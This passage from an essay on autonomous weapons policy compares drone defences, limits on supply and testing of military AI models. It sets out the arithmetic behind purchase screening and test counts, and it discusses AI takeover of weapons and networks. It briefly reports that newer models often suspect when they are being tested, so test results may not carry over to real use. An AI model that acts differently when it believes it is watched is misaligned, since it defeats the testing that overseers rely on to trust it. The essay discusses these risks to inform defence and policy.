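| Defences against drones | Help a great deal, even against piloted drones | Stop the drones but not the model that directs them | Can stop stray drones, but automated guns make errors too |
| Limits on supply | Hinder very large attacks more than small ones | Leave fewer weapons for an AI to take over | Hardly help |
| Testing the AI models that armed forces use | Helps little against a commander with authority | Helps if the model behaves in war as it did in the test | Helps a great deal |

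Defences work whatever the attacker's motive. A net stops a drone sent by a murderer as well as one that has mistaken a farm trailer for a target. Of these measures, only defences would have done much to help the people of Kherson.

Defenses against drones also make massacres more expensive. If defenders stopped four out of five of the drones that would otherwise have killed someone, each death would cost the attacker five times as much. A government could still afford that, but a small group would need five times as many drones to kill the same number of people, and would find it harder to hide them.

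Aguirre prefers defences that can't be used to attack, especially those without AI. An automatic gun that fires at anything small and fast is an autonomous weapon with the same faults as the Patriot. A network of such guns also gives an intruder another system to capture. Nets and shelters avoid both problems, but they can't cover a city.

Limits on supply work best against attackers who need a lot of equipment. Suppose sellers report suspicious orders, and each purchase of parts for 1,000 drones has a 5% chance of alerting the police. A group that wants 1,000 drones will probably get them. A group that wants 200,000 has to make 200 such purchases, and its chance of never alerting the police is about one in 30,000. This calculation assumes that sellers cooperate and that the purchases look unconnected, and it doesn't apply to a state that owns a drone factory. Russian units got around export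 controls fairly easily, but they had government support.

Dubber and Lazar recommend similar measures against AI agents that attack computer networks. They want states to keep such agents from rogue actors, research defences against them, and equip vital services, such as water and electricity, with backups that don't depend on computers. The backups are the most interesting measure for weapons policy because they limit the damage from any kind of AI takeover, including one that doesn't involve drones. They are also useful after attacks by people, as when staff can run a pumping station by hand after a Russian missile strike.

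Testing targets unwanted goals more directly than any other measure, but specialists were slow to discuss it. When a committee of the UK Parliament asked Russell in 2023 what international standards governments needed for developing, testing and using these weapons, he said he knew of very little discussion. An army can run tests without a treaty, and it has a selfish reason to do so, since its own soldiers will be near the weapons. A good test for a planning model would include situations that ordinary exercises leave out, such as a ceasefire halfway through an attack or a new limit that makes the mission impossible.

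Even a model that breaks no limits in testing may break them in use. If it breaks none in 300 test missions, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that it breaks them in fewer than about 1% of such missions. An army that then runs 10,000 missions could still see up to 100 violations. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the army would need about 30,000 test missions without a violation. These figures assume that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real missions, which is doubtful because newer models often suspect when someone is testing them.

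Tests also do little to prevent misuse by the people in charge. A leader planning a coup would want a model that passes every test of obedience, unless outsiders can see which orders the testers tried, and armies will be reluctant to disclose those orders. An army that finds a dangerous fault may even keep it secret, because a rival that uses the same model will have the same fault.
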